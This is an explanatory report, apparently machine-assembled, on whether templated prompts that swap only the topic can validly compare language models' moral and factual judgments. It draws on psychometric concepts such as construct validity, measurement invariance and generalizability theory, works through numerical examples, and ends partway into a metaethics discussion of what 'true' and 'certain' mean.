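# Validity of templated prompts for measuring language models' moral and factual judgments

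## What is a templated prompt, and why change only the topic?

A templated prompt is a question made by inserting a topic into fixed wording, called a template. Researchers often use these prompts to study the judgments of language models, which are AI systems that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They ask a model the same question many times and change only the topic. One use of this method is to compare how a model handles moral and factual subjects.

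In the template "How confident are you, from 0 to 100, that {claim}?", the braces mark a slot that a researcher could fill with a moral claim (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong), a factual one (Boston is further north than Los Angeles) or an aesthetic one (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). All three are adapted from statements that Goodwin and Darley (2008) put to fifty Princeton undergraduates in *The psychology of meta-ethics*.

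If a model answers 97, 99 and 55, the researcher would like to conclude that it holds the moral claim about as firmly as the geographical one, and far more firmly than the claim about singers. The words outside the slot are identical in all three questions, so the difference in the answers must originate in what filled the slot. With a few hundred claims of each kind, the result begins to look like a finding about whether the model treats morality as close to fact or close to taste. Goodwin and Darley reached a conclusion of this kind about people. On average, the students they studied treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific facts, and clearly more objective than social conventions or tastes.

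*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt template as a function with one or more variables, and a prompt as an instance of that template. In this report, the template is the fixed text with its slot. The topic term is the word, phrase or claim that fills the slot, and an item is one template filled with one topic term. The domain is the class the topic belongs to, such as moral or factual. The example above has one template, three topic terms, three items and three domains.

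### "Non-moral" does not mean "factual"

People judge by many standards that are not moral, so a topic that isn't moral is not necessarily factual. For example, "Interrupting the speaker is rude" is not obviously a moral claim, but it is also not a fact like the latitude of Boston. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists moral, social, conventional, epistemic, aesthetic and organizational norms as common kinds, and adds that how to divide them is much debated. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on normativity treats morality as the paradigm case of a far more widespread phenomenon that also includes practical rationality, the arbitrary rules of traffic or games, and the norms for forming beliefs.

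Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, built their test items around this distinction. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one version is better than the other by some standard:

| Standard | Better version, with the worse one in brackets |
|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting (mocking) a crying child at the playground |
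| Prudence | Inspecting (forgetting) the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting (avoiding) the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming (hacking) the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying (trusting) a surprising statistic before citing it |

The last four rows are other normative topics, which require judging someone's conduct or work by a standard that is not specifically moral. Liga and colleagues contrast both groups with descriptive topics, such as a harvest after a severe drought, in which nobody's conduct is at issue. Even descriptive topics are not factual in the way that the claim about Boston is, because a phrase like "the harvest after a drought" is neither true nor false, though the harvest itself can be good or bad.

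How to interpret a gap therefore depends on the comparison group. If a model treats moral items differently from items about geography, the cause could be their moral content, but it could equally be that they call for an evaluation of any kind, or that geography questions have answers one can look up. Adding items about etiquette and prudence, which are evaluative but not moral, helps separate the first two explanations, which a study with only factual controls cannot do. Some philosophers hold that ethical statements are factual too, so this report follows Goodwin and Darley in using "factual" only for general empirical or scientific knowledge that is clearly not ethical.

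### Three designs

Researchers have used three methods to compare domains under "the same" prompt, and only one of them changes only the topic.

The most direct way to change only the topic is to swap the claim inside a fixed question. Goodwin and Darley had students rate 26 statements on the same six-point scale of agreement and mark each as true, false or an opinion. They later told the students that somebody disagreed with them about some of the statements, and asked whether that person must be mistaken. The questions stayed the same, but the statements differed in wording as well as topic. The ethical example calls a bank robbery "a morally bad action", while the example about convention calls wearing pajamas to a seminar "wrong behavior". Swapping the statement therefore also changed the cue words, which signal what standard to apply.

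Liga and colleagues were more careful about this. In one of their conditions, every phrase comes before the bare word "is", whichever standard it belongs to, and the moral and other normative phrases share the same sentence patterns and length. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) swaps topics on a much larger scale. It combines 3,916 templates, collected from real users' requests for writing help ("write a blog about …"), with 212 political issues in three framings (neutral, positive and negative), giving 2,490,576 prompts. All the topics are political, so IssueBench is a good example of how to swap topics at scale but offers no moral-factual comparison.

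Other researchers keep the topic and change the template by swapping its domain word. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) started from 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, and wrote each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. Models rated each of the 68 sentences from -10 to +10, once from morally wrong to morally virtuous and once from ungrammatical to perfectly grammatical. A parallel set of sentences mentioned cheap or expensive objects, and the models rated those for economic value. This is a good way to find out whether a model distinguishes between different kinds of "good". Many of the models tested did not, and gave lower grammaticality ratings to well-formed sentences that described wrongdoing.

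The remaining option is to recast existing datasets in one format. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) drew 1,000 factual items in equal parts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. They drew another 2,000 items from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. They turned every item into a choice between Option A and Option B so that one metric could serve both domains and the number of options would not differ between them, and because two options suit the way ETHICS is written. They also chose MMLU questions from the humanities and social sciences to bring the subject matter of the two domains closer together.

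Even in a shared format, the items still differ in more than topic. Different people wrote them for different purposes, and the "right" answer means something different in each set. Kim and Flanigan say they use the ETHICS labels as a reference point, not as moral truth. When a model behaves differently on the two halves of such a test, the topic is one of several possible explanations.

Only the claim-swapping design changes the topic alone, and only when the claims match in form and contain no cue words. Few published benchmarks for language models meet that standard. Much of what researchers know about models' moral and factual judgments under a common prompt comes from closely related designs.

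### How an answer becomes a number

A comparison also needs a score, and there are four usual ways to get one.

The least intrusive method is to read the model's next-word probabilities without letting it write anything. After "Comforting a crying child at the playground is", Liga and colleagues added up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", "right" and "good", and subtracted those of 14 negative words. But many ordinary words can follow "is", so a model may put little probability on evaluative words, and the score then reflects only a small part of its prediction. One small model put only 2 to 16% of its probability on evaluative words when the prompt didn't include "morally". Adding two example sentences before the prompt, one about a sunny day and one about a flat tire, raised this to between 31 and 63%.

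Forced choice avoids the problem by naming the permitted answers. Kim and Flanigan had models reply "Option A" or "Option B", and made each letter the benchmark answer half of the time so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for a judgment. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) combined forced choice with probabilities by assigning random letters to the verdicts "It's good", "It's acceptable" and "It's wrong" and comparing the probabilities of the letters. Researchers must still decide how to phrase the choice, which is why MoralChoice, a survey of moral dilemmas used in the same study, comes in six question forms.

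Rating scales give finer answers than a choice between two letters, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. In the ratings that Cho and colleagues collected, +10 means perfect grammar on one scale and a value above a million dollars on another. Researchers can reasonably ask whether two actions get different moral ratings, or whether moral and economic ratings rise and fall together, but it makes much less sense to say that a sentence rated 7 for grammar and 5 for economic value is "more" grammatical than valuable.

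Finally, a researcher can let the model write freely and classify the result. Röttger and colleagues had another language model sort responses into five stances, from entirely in favor of an issue to entirely against it, with a separate class for refusals. On 500 responses that people had labeled, the classifier scored 0.77 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Most of its errors confused "entirely" with "mostly" on the same side of an issue. The researchers accepted these errors because earlier work had shown that models often take different stances in multiple-choice tests than in open writing. Kim and Flanigan likewise acknowledge that their own format, a choice between two options, may make models look readier to change their answers than they would be in open conversation.

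### From fill-in-the-blank tests to generated dilemmas

Researchers first used templates on language models to test factual knowledge. The cloze test, in which a person restores a deleted word, dates to 1953, according to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues applied it to models such as BERT, an early system trained to fill in missing words. They took facts written as triples (Dante, born in, Florence), wrote one template by hand for most types of relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and checked how highly the model ranked the correct word among about 21,000 candidates. The collection, called LAMA, became one of the most widely used tests of its kind.

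Within months, other researchers changed the templates by inserting a negation into each statement or putting a misleading word such as "Talk?" in front of it (*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, 2019). According to the 2021 review, BERT's accuracy fell steeply under such changes. Some researchers later stopped using hand-written templates and instead hid words in naturally occurring text. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) compares the two approaches.

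Moral templates appeared at about the same time. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, extended an earlier system, the Moral Choice Machine, which had ten fixed questions with a slot for an action: "Should I …?", "Is it allowed to …?". The system did not write an answer. It turned the question and two opposite replies into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computed

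bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question),

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive value means that the question lies nearer to "yes". Averaging over the ten questions gave each action its score, and the method could tell killing people from killing time.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human judgments that took a short description of a situation and returned a verdict in a few words. In its published examples, throwing a ball was okay, throwing a metal ball was dangerous, and throwing a meatball was rude. Only the object changed, but the standard behind the verdict shifted from permission to safety to manners, which complicates comparisons between domains.

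Later work systematically varied what filled the template. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) assembled 148 short stories about breaking three rules, including the rule against cutting in line, and varied who gains, who loses and by how much. About 5% of human respondents said it was OK for a traveler with three hours until a flight to skip ahead, and 88% said so for a diabetic who urgently needed sugar. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) diagrammed the causes and effects in a dilemma, had GPT-4 fill in the agent, action, harm and benefit, and assembled the pieces into eight controlled versions of each of 50 scenarios, for a total of 400 items.

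### What the method offers and what it assumes

As Fränken and colleagues explain, templates are appealing because they could offer both scale and quality. Large collections of stories from the internet or from crowdworkers are uneven in quality, and psychologists' carefully controlled vignettes are few. Once a question works for one topic, the researcher can also pair every moral item with a factual item in the same words, which provides a matched comparison without extra work.

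Comparing answers to a templated prompt assumes that the question measures the same thing whatever topic fills the slot. For example, "confident" has to mean the same thing when applied to the bank robbery as when applied to Boston. Identical wording does not guarantee this, a problem that specialists in psychological measurement discuss under the names construct validity and measurement invariance.

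Petroni and colleagues found that, for some relations, certain templates worked better than others at retrieving the same fact, so they described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. If one wording retrieves Dante's birthplace, the model contains that fact, and a better wording could only retrieve more. This defense works for a test of knowledge because there is a correct answer to retrieve. It doesn't work for "Should I lie to a friend?", where no wording counts as the successful one. It also doesn't work for comparisons, because two lower bounds put no limit on the difference between the true values. A template that happens to suit facts better than morals can therefore produce a gap where the model has none.

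## What must hold before moral and factual scores can be compared?

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. A psychologist who uses a questionnaire to draw conclusions about people's anxiety has to show that their answers depend on it. The concepts psychologists developed for this purpose also apply to templated prompts, but their usual tests compare different people answering the same questions, whereas a moral-factual comparison has the same models answering different questions.

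### Constructs, reliability and validity

A construct is a property that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". This report applies the term to models instead of people. For the prompt "How confident are you, from 0 to 100, that {claim}?", the construct is the model's confidence in the claim.

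Some tests don't need a construct. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks may care only whether the scores predict who will do the job well. Construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, matters when no outside criterion settles what the score should be. Researchers can check a model's factual scores by testing whether about nine in ten of the claims it rates at 90 are true. They have no such check for moral scores, so good results on factual claims are little evidence of how well the template works on moral ones.

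Reliability is a less demanding property than validity. A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when researchers repeat it or put it in equivalent words. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Asking a model the same question twice tests reliability, while comparing its stated confidence with whether it keeps its answer when a user objects comes closer to testing validity.

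A measure can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a set of personality and risk-taking tests. On tests where a high answer nearly always counted toward the trait, Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how closely a test's items are related, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. But on tests that balanced items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool", the average correlation between items fell to near zero. The models mostly favored one end of the scale regardless of an item's content, and five of them gave the same number to every item in a 300-item inventory. Across five personality traits, this kind of bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation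 between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

Campbell and Fiske wanted two kinds of evidence for validity. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it does not track constructs from which it should differ. One of their examples closely resembles a topic-swapping design. Interviewers assessed people's attitudes toward their father, their boss and their peers, and much of the agreement between these topics apparently came from the interview. Attitudes toward father and boss correlated at 0.64, and attitudes toward father and peers at 0.65. A general attitude to authority might explain the first correlation but not the second, because peers have no authority. When the same people described their boss on a trait checklist, the results correlated at −0.10 with the interview assessments of their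 attitude toward the boss.

Campbell and Fiske concluded that every test is a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait and the way of asking. Separating the two requires measuring several traits with several methods. A study that puts hundreds of topics through one template uses only one method, so it cannot separate them.

### Three accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what makes it valid to read a score as a measure of something. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three main accounts as they apply to language models.

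In Cronbach and Meehl's account, the oldest, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations, or nomological network, and a test is valid if its scores show those relations. They imagined a test of proneness to anxiety that correlated at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its negligible correlations with social class and career aims also supported its validity, because a test that measured academic ambition should have correlated with both.

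To apply this to the confidence template, a researcher would write down the network of expected relationships before collecting data. For example, a model that reports more confidence in a claim should give it up less often under pressure and hedge less when writing freely about it, and the score should not depend on the claim's length. These relationships must then hold about as strongly for moral claims as for factual ones. If reported confidence predicts whether the model keeps its claims under pressure in geography but not in ethics, the same score means different things in the two domains.

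When an expected correlation fails to appear, it is hard to tell whether the measure or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design for language models is still immature. This advice is harder to follow for moral topics, where a model's confidence might really be less connected to its other behavior. The program also takes a lot of work. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists carry it out, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

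Samuel Messick proposed a second account in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. On this account, validity depends on the argument that leads from a score to its interpretation and use. The researcher states each step of the argument and supports it with evidence. For the confidence template, the steps might be that the number records the model's answer correctly, that other acceptable templates would give similar numbers, and that the numbers predict how the model behaves outside the test. Comparing moral and factual scores adds another step, which is that a ten-point difference on the scale means the same in both domains.

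The amount of evidence the argument needs depends on its conclusion. A company that only wants to know what users see when they ask this exact question can report that the scores are lower for moral claims without a theory of confidence. A researcher who concludes that the model treats morality as a matter of taste needs evidence for every step of the argument. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in defining the construct, and people who disagree about what "confidence in a moral claim" means need that help most.

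In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler and more demanding account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this account, a topic-swapping template is valid only if the model has some state of confidence, and the comparison is sound only if that same state produces both the moral and the factual answers. Borsboom and colleagues thought that correlations could never establish this, "no matter what their size".

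Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) adopt the causal account in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They point out that it is easier to test on models than on people, because researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or context and observe what happens to the scores. In a simple version, researchers would give a model strong new evidence for a factual claim and a strong new argument for a moral one, then check whether both scores rise. Freiesleben doubts that models have attributes like "reasoning" or "morality" in the required sense, and notes that researchers who study models' internals have mostly identified mechanisms for much narrower things, such as addition.

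For topic swapping, the accounts differ less in practice than in philosophy, because both require researchers to validate the template separately for facts and for morals. The causal account describes the possible failure more clearly: the word "confident" could elicit answers that depend on different things for facts and for morals. The network of correlations is the more practical way to look for that failure, because researchers can easily test a model on additional tasks. Neither account specifies how similar the two measurements have to be, which is the subject of measurement invariance.

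### Measurement invariance

William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. In the notation of Sühr and colleagues, a score X is measurement invariant with respect to a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every group and every value y, where ξ is the construct and F is the distribution of scores. In words, once you know how much of the construct somebody has, knowing their group tells you nothing more about their score. To apply the definition to a template, replace the group with the domain. If a model is equally confident in a moral claim and a factual one, the two claims should have the same chance of receiving any given score.

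Researchers usually work with a simpler, linear form:

score = intercept + loading × construct + noise

The intercept is the expected score when the construct is zero, and the loading is how much that score rises when the construct rises by one unit. Sühr and colleagues illustrate loadings with a personality test item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. These loadings are standardized, so squaring them gives the share of the item's variance that the trait explains, which was 36% for people and about 6% for the model.

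Psychologists test invariance in stages, and each stage permits more comparisons:

| What is equal in both domains | Usual name | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: the same templates reflect the same construct | Configural invariance | Whether the construct can be measured in both domains, but no sizes |
| Structure and loadings | Metric invariance | Differences between models, including differences in their moral-factual gaps |
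| Structure, loadings and intercepts | Scalar invariance | Average levels, such as whether models are more confident about facts than morals |

To test each stage, researchers force another set of parameters to be equal across groups and check how much worse the statistical model fits. A common rule is that the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, should fall by no more than 0.01. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) describes a questionnaire for which the index never fell by more than 0.002, so the researchers could compare average scores between men and women or between science students and others. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), researchers had language models simulate male and female respondents. Forcing the loadings to be equal lowered the index only from 0.954 to 0.953, but forcing the intercepts to be equal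 as well lowered it to 0.932. The questionnaire had the same structure and loadings for both groups but probably not the same intercepts.

That combination would be especially troublesome for a moral-factual comparison because the template would look right in every other respect, including how it ranks models in each domain, but the average gap between moral and factual scores would be wrong.

Some researchers consider these requirements too strict. Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of "emancipative values", rejects strict invariance as a condition for comparing countries, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. Another analysis found that his index lacks invariance across cultural zones, except for the part about topics such as abortion. But a difference in intercepts adds directly to a measured moral-factual gap, so a researcher who doesn't require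 equal intercepts still needs another reason to believe the difference is small.

### The same models, different items

Most invariance studies compare different groups of respondents, such as men and women or speakers of different languages. In a topic-swapping study, the same models answer throughout and only the items differ. The standard tests still apply if the researcher treats each model as a respondent, each template as an indicator (one of several observable signs of the same construct), and the two domains as two occasions of the same test. Psychologists do something similar when they check whether a questionnaire worked the same way for patients before and after therapy.

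The researcher first averages each model's scores over all the items in a domain, separately for each template. The linear form then becomes

score(model, template, domain) = intercept(template, domain) + loading(template, domain) × confidence(model, domain) + noise

and the question is whether each template has the same intercept and loading in the moral domain as in the factual one.

This test needs many models because a loading is a slope. It measures how much the score rises from less confident models to more confident ones, and a single model supplies only one point. A researcher with one model could treat individual claims as respondents, but the result would apply only to that model. The models should also be reasonably independent, which is hard to arrange. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on a few pretrained ones,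 and that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be.

The test also needs several templates. With only one, the researcher cannot tell a low intercept from low confidence. If two templates give different gaps between moral and factual scores, at least one must be wrong, but the data don't show which. With three or more, the researcher can identify one that gives a different gap from the rest, provided most are sound. But if every template lowers moral scores by the same amount, the data look the same as they would if the models were less confident about morals. To fix the scale, the researcher has to assume that at least one template, called an anchor, has the same intercept in both domains. The justification has to come from outside the test.

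The closest published analogue, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), compares languages instead of domains. About 100 models answered translated versions of two benchmarks, one of arithmetic problems in 11 languages and one of general knowledge in 7. The paper estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination in each language. Difficulty plays a role similar to an intercept. Discrimination, which resembles a loading, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On the arithmetic benchmark, agreement across languages was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means that all languages rank the questions identically.

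Dhar and colleagues then looked for questions that had become harder or easier relative to English. They could not assume that a model is equally able in every language, so they used the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. About 48% of the remaining arithmetic questions and 32% of the remaining general-knowledge questions had shifted significantly, even though they were translations of the same questions with the same correct answers. Moral and factual claims have much less in common than these translations do, so researchers should test whether intercepts and loadings are equal before relying on that assumption.

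### A worked example

In this invented example, a model's true confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.80 for both moral and factual claims. Two templates measure factual confidence perfectly. Template 1 lowers moral scores by 0.15, perhaps because its wording suggests that moral questions have no settled answers. Template 2 raises moral scores by 0.10.

| | Factual score | Moral score | Apparent gap (moral minus factual) |
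|---|---|---|---|
| True confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Template 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Template 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

A researcher using one template would report that the model is less sure of morals than of facts, and a researcher using the other would report the opposite. Both results would be reliable, since each template gives the same gap every time. Averaging the two gaps gives −0.025, which is close to the true gap only because the two errors happen to have opposite signs.

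Some comparisons remain valid despite this problem. Suppose a second model's true confidence is 0.80 for facts and 0.60 for morals. Its measured gap is −0.35 with template 1 and −0.10 with template 2. Both values are wrong, but each is 0.20 lower than the first model's gap on the same template, which is the correct difference. Because the templates' loadings are right and only their intercepts are wrong, the error cancels when a researcher compares one model's gap with another's. Researchers who doubt that their intercepts are equal can therefore still ask which models distinguish most between morals and facts.

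Unequal loadings also invalidate that comparison. Suppose a third template has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0 for factual claims, but a loading of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.40 for moral claims. In both domains, model A has a true confidence of 0.90 and model B has 0.70.

| | True confidence, both domains | Factual score | Moral score | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
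| Model B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Difference between models | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |

The models' scores on moral claims differ by 0.10 when the true difference is 0.20, so a researcher might conclude that models agree more about ethics than about facts. Model A also appears less sure of morals than of facts, and model B more sure, although neither model's confidence actually differs between the two domains. The average over both models is 0.80 in each domain, so comparing the averages would not reveal the error. The moral scores correctly show only that A is more confident than B.

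### Where the variation comes from

The example has two or three templates with known errors. In practice, the errors are unknown and the researcher has to estimate how much they matter. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for tests scored by human raters, does this by dividing the variation in scores among the conditions of measurement. For a topic-swapping study, the division is

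score = overall mean + model + template + domain + item + interactions + noise

where each item belongs to one domain. An interaction is an effect that one condition has only in combination with another. For example, a model-by-domain interaction means that some models have larger moral-factual gaps than others, which may be the finding the researcher is after. A template-by-domain interaction is the part of the gap that changes when the template changes.

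Subtracting average factual scores from average moral scores for the same models and templates cancels effects that are equal in both domains, such as a template that raises every score by 0.20 or a model's constant bias toward high numbers. The difference still includes the template-by-domain interaction, which is how much more a template shifts one domain's scores than the other's. General measures of how much answers depend on wording can therefore overstate or understate the effect on the gap. A template may move all scores a lot without affecting the gap, or barely change the overall average while lowering moral scores and raising factual ones.

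Repeating each prompt helps separate these terms from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that, in benchmarks that use a model as the judge, random variation is indistinguishable from the highest-order interaction when there is only a single run, so the researchers used three.

For a fixed set of models, T templates and N items per domain, the sampling variance of the average gap is approximately

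V(template) / T + V(item) / N + V(rest) / (T × N)

where V(template) is the variance of the gap from one template to another. Suppose the gap varies across templates with a standard deviation of 0.12. Its standard error from this source alone is 0.12 / √T, which comes to about 0.07 with 3 templates and 0.03 with 20. Three templates are worse than this makes them look, because the researcher has to estimate the 0.12 from the same three gaps. A conventional 95% interval allows for that, and would extend about 0.30 on either side of the average with 3 templates but only 0.06 with 20.

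Adding more items does not reduce the first term. If a researcher puts 200 moral and 200 factual claims through one template, and scores in each domain have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error from the choice of claims is 0.025. A researcher who ignored templates would report that figure, but the actual uncertainty about the gap is nearly five times larger.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed the same problem with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Models judged the answers in place of the voters, and Messing calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge with one prompt. The intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. More data narrowed the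 intervals, but they were centered on the wrong value.

The size of the template terms varies widely between studies. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, Messing found that the prompt terms made up only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) asked 13 small open models to answer personality tests as five different people, and varied the instructions, wording and answer symbols without changing their meaning. For many test items, these changes explained more of the variation than the choice of person did. The contrast between the studies may arise partly because exam questions have one correct answer and personality items don't. If so, a moral-factual study would combine a domain where templates matter little with one where they matter a lot. Neither study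 estimated how much a moral-factual gap varies between templates, so researchers have to measure that themselves.

A researcher can avoid the problem by narrowing the conclusion. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains that if a claim is only about the conditions tested, their interactions count as part of what is being measured instead of as error. In simulated ratings, treating three models as the only ones of interest raised a reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. Similarly, a researcher who concludes only that moral scores were lower under three specific templates doesn't need to allow for other templates, but few readers would be interested in such a narrow conclusion.

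### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

Using 20 templates reduces errors that differ from one template to the next. To see what it leaves behind, write the gap that each template gives as

gap(template) = true gap + shared bias + deviation(template)

Averaging over more templates shrinks the deviations toward zero, because some are positive and others negative, but it doesn't reduce the bias that all the templates share. Suppose there is no true gap, but all 20 templates ask for a number, and models have learned to give lower numbers whenever a subject sounds controversial. If this lowers moral scores by 0.08, the average gap will be about −0.08 with a standard error of 0.03. This would look like a solid result because it is nearly three standard errors from zero.

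Good agreement between templates and high reliability scores do not rule out a shared bias. Kishore simulated three models grading students' written requests under four versions of the instructions, and gave the models a preference for longer answers that human graders did not share. The combined score had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average human grade, so the standard checks did not reveal the bias. The preference increased the apparent signal because it made the models' scores differ more between students. Kishore could detect it only by comparing the difference between model and human grades with the length of each answer.

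Finding a shared bias requires pairs of templates on which the bias shifts both scores in the same direction and the construct shifts them in opposite directions. Meyer and colleagues used such pairs to separate traits from the habit of favoring one end of a scale. A model that tends to give high numbers will score high on both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", while a real tendency to worry raises the first score and lowers the second. Half the difference between the average scores on the two kinds of item measures the trait, and half their sum measures the bias. For the confidence template, a researcher could add "How doubtful is it that {claim}?". If a model answers 0.70 to the question about confidence and 0.40 to the one about doubt, its confidence comes out as 0.50 + (0.70 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.65, and its bias toward high numbers as (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 − 0.50 = 0.05.

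Reverse-worded questions help only with biases that don't depend on the question's meaning. A model that has learned to sound uncertain about ethics would rate its confidence lower and its doubt higher, just as a truly uncertain model would. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about social desirability, noting that a model that answers so as to seem agreeable scores high on agreeableness whichever way the items are worded. To detect such a bias, a researcher needs a method that doesn't ask the model to describe itself, such as recording whether it changes its verdict when someone disagrees.

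Templates should differ enough that they are unlikely to share the same bias, but they must still measure the same construct, or the variation between them will no longer be error. Messing requires that alternative prompts keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. In the MMLU analysis, a fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

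It is harder to tell whether differently worded prompts are equivalent than to spot a faulty answer format. "How certain are you that…?", "How likely is it to be true that…?" and "How confident are you that…?" are plausibly the same question when the claim is a factual one about Boston. Whether they are also the same for a moral claim about robbing a bank depends on what people mean by "certain" and "true" when they apply those words to morality.

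## Do "true", "correct" and "certain" mean the same for moral and factual statements?

The answer depends on what a moral statement is, and philosophers disagree about that. For example, the template "Is it true that {claim}?" can be filled with "Boston is further north than Los Angeles" or with "stealing is wrong". The first question is plainly about a fact. Whether the second is too is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true.

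### Three views of the moral question

Moral realists believe that facts about right and wrong hold whatever anybody thinks, so they see moral and factual questions as the same kind of question. Stealing would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, just as Boston would stay where it is if everyone misremembered the map. A realist therefore accepts the wording of the shared template and takes a "yes" to report a belief in both cases. The realist may still expect lower confidence about ethics, because moral answers can't be looked up the way a city's location can.

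Expressivists think that people use moral sentences to express attitudes such as disapproval. Expressivism is a form of non-cognitivism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists hold roughly that moral statements have "no substantial truth conditions" and do not typically express beliefs. If they are right, someone who answers "yes" about Boston reports a belief about the world, while someone who gives the same answer about stealing expresses opposition to it, which is closer to a desire.

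On a minimal view of truth, saying that it is true that stealing is wrong is just saying that stealing is wrong. The same holds for factual statements. Many current expressivists accept this view because it lets them call moral claims true without giving up their account of moral judgment. If the view is right, the word "true" does no harm in a shared template, and deleting "Is it true that" should not change the answers in either domain, which researchers can check. But a realist and an expressivist who both oppose stealing will both answer "yes" to "Is it true that stealing is wrong?", so the answer is no evidence that the respondent regards morality as factual.

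"Certain" is harder to explain for moral statements than "true". Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson point out in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020) that people can be more or less certain that euthanasia is permissible, just as they can be about whether there is life on other planets. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that this is awkward for expressivists, who take moral judgments to be desire-like attitudes. Someone can be sure that jumping a queue is slightly wrong, but only half sure that eating meat is wrong, while being convinced that it is gravely wrong if it is wrong at all. Beliefs can differ in both ways, because the gravity is part of what the person believes and the certainty is how firmly they believe it. A desire-like attitude has a strength, but if that strength corresponds to gravity, something else has to correspond to certainty.

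One reply is that to be certain of a moral claim is to be motivated to act on it. Ridge, who used to defend a version of this reply, describes Bykvist and Olson's objection that certainty needs a scale from 0 to 1. It is easy to understand having no motivation, but hard to say what the maximum would be.

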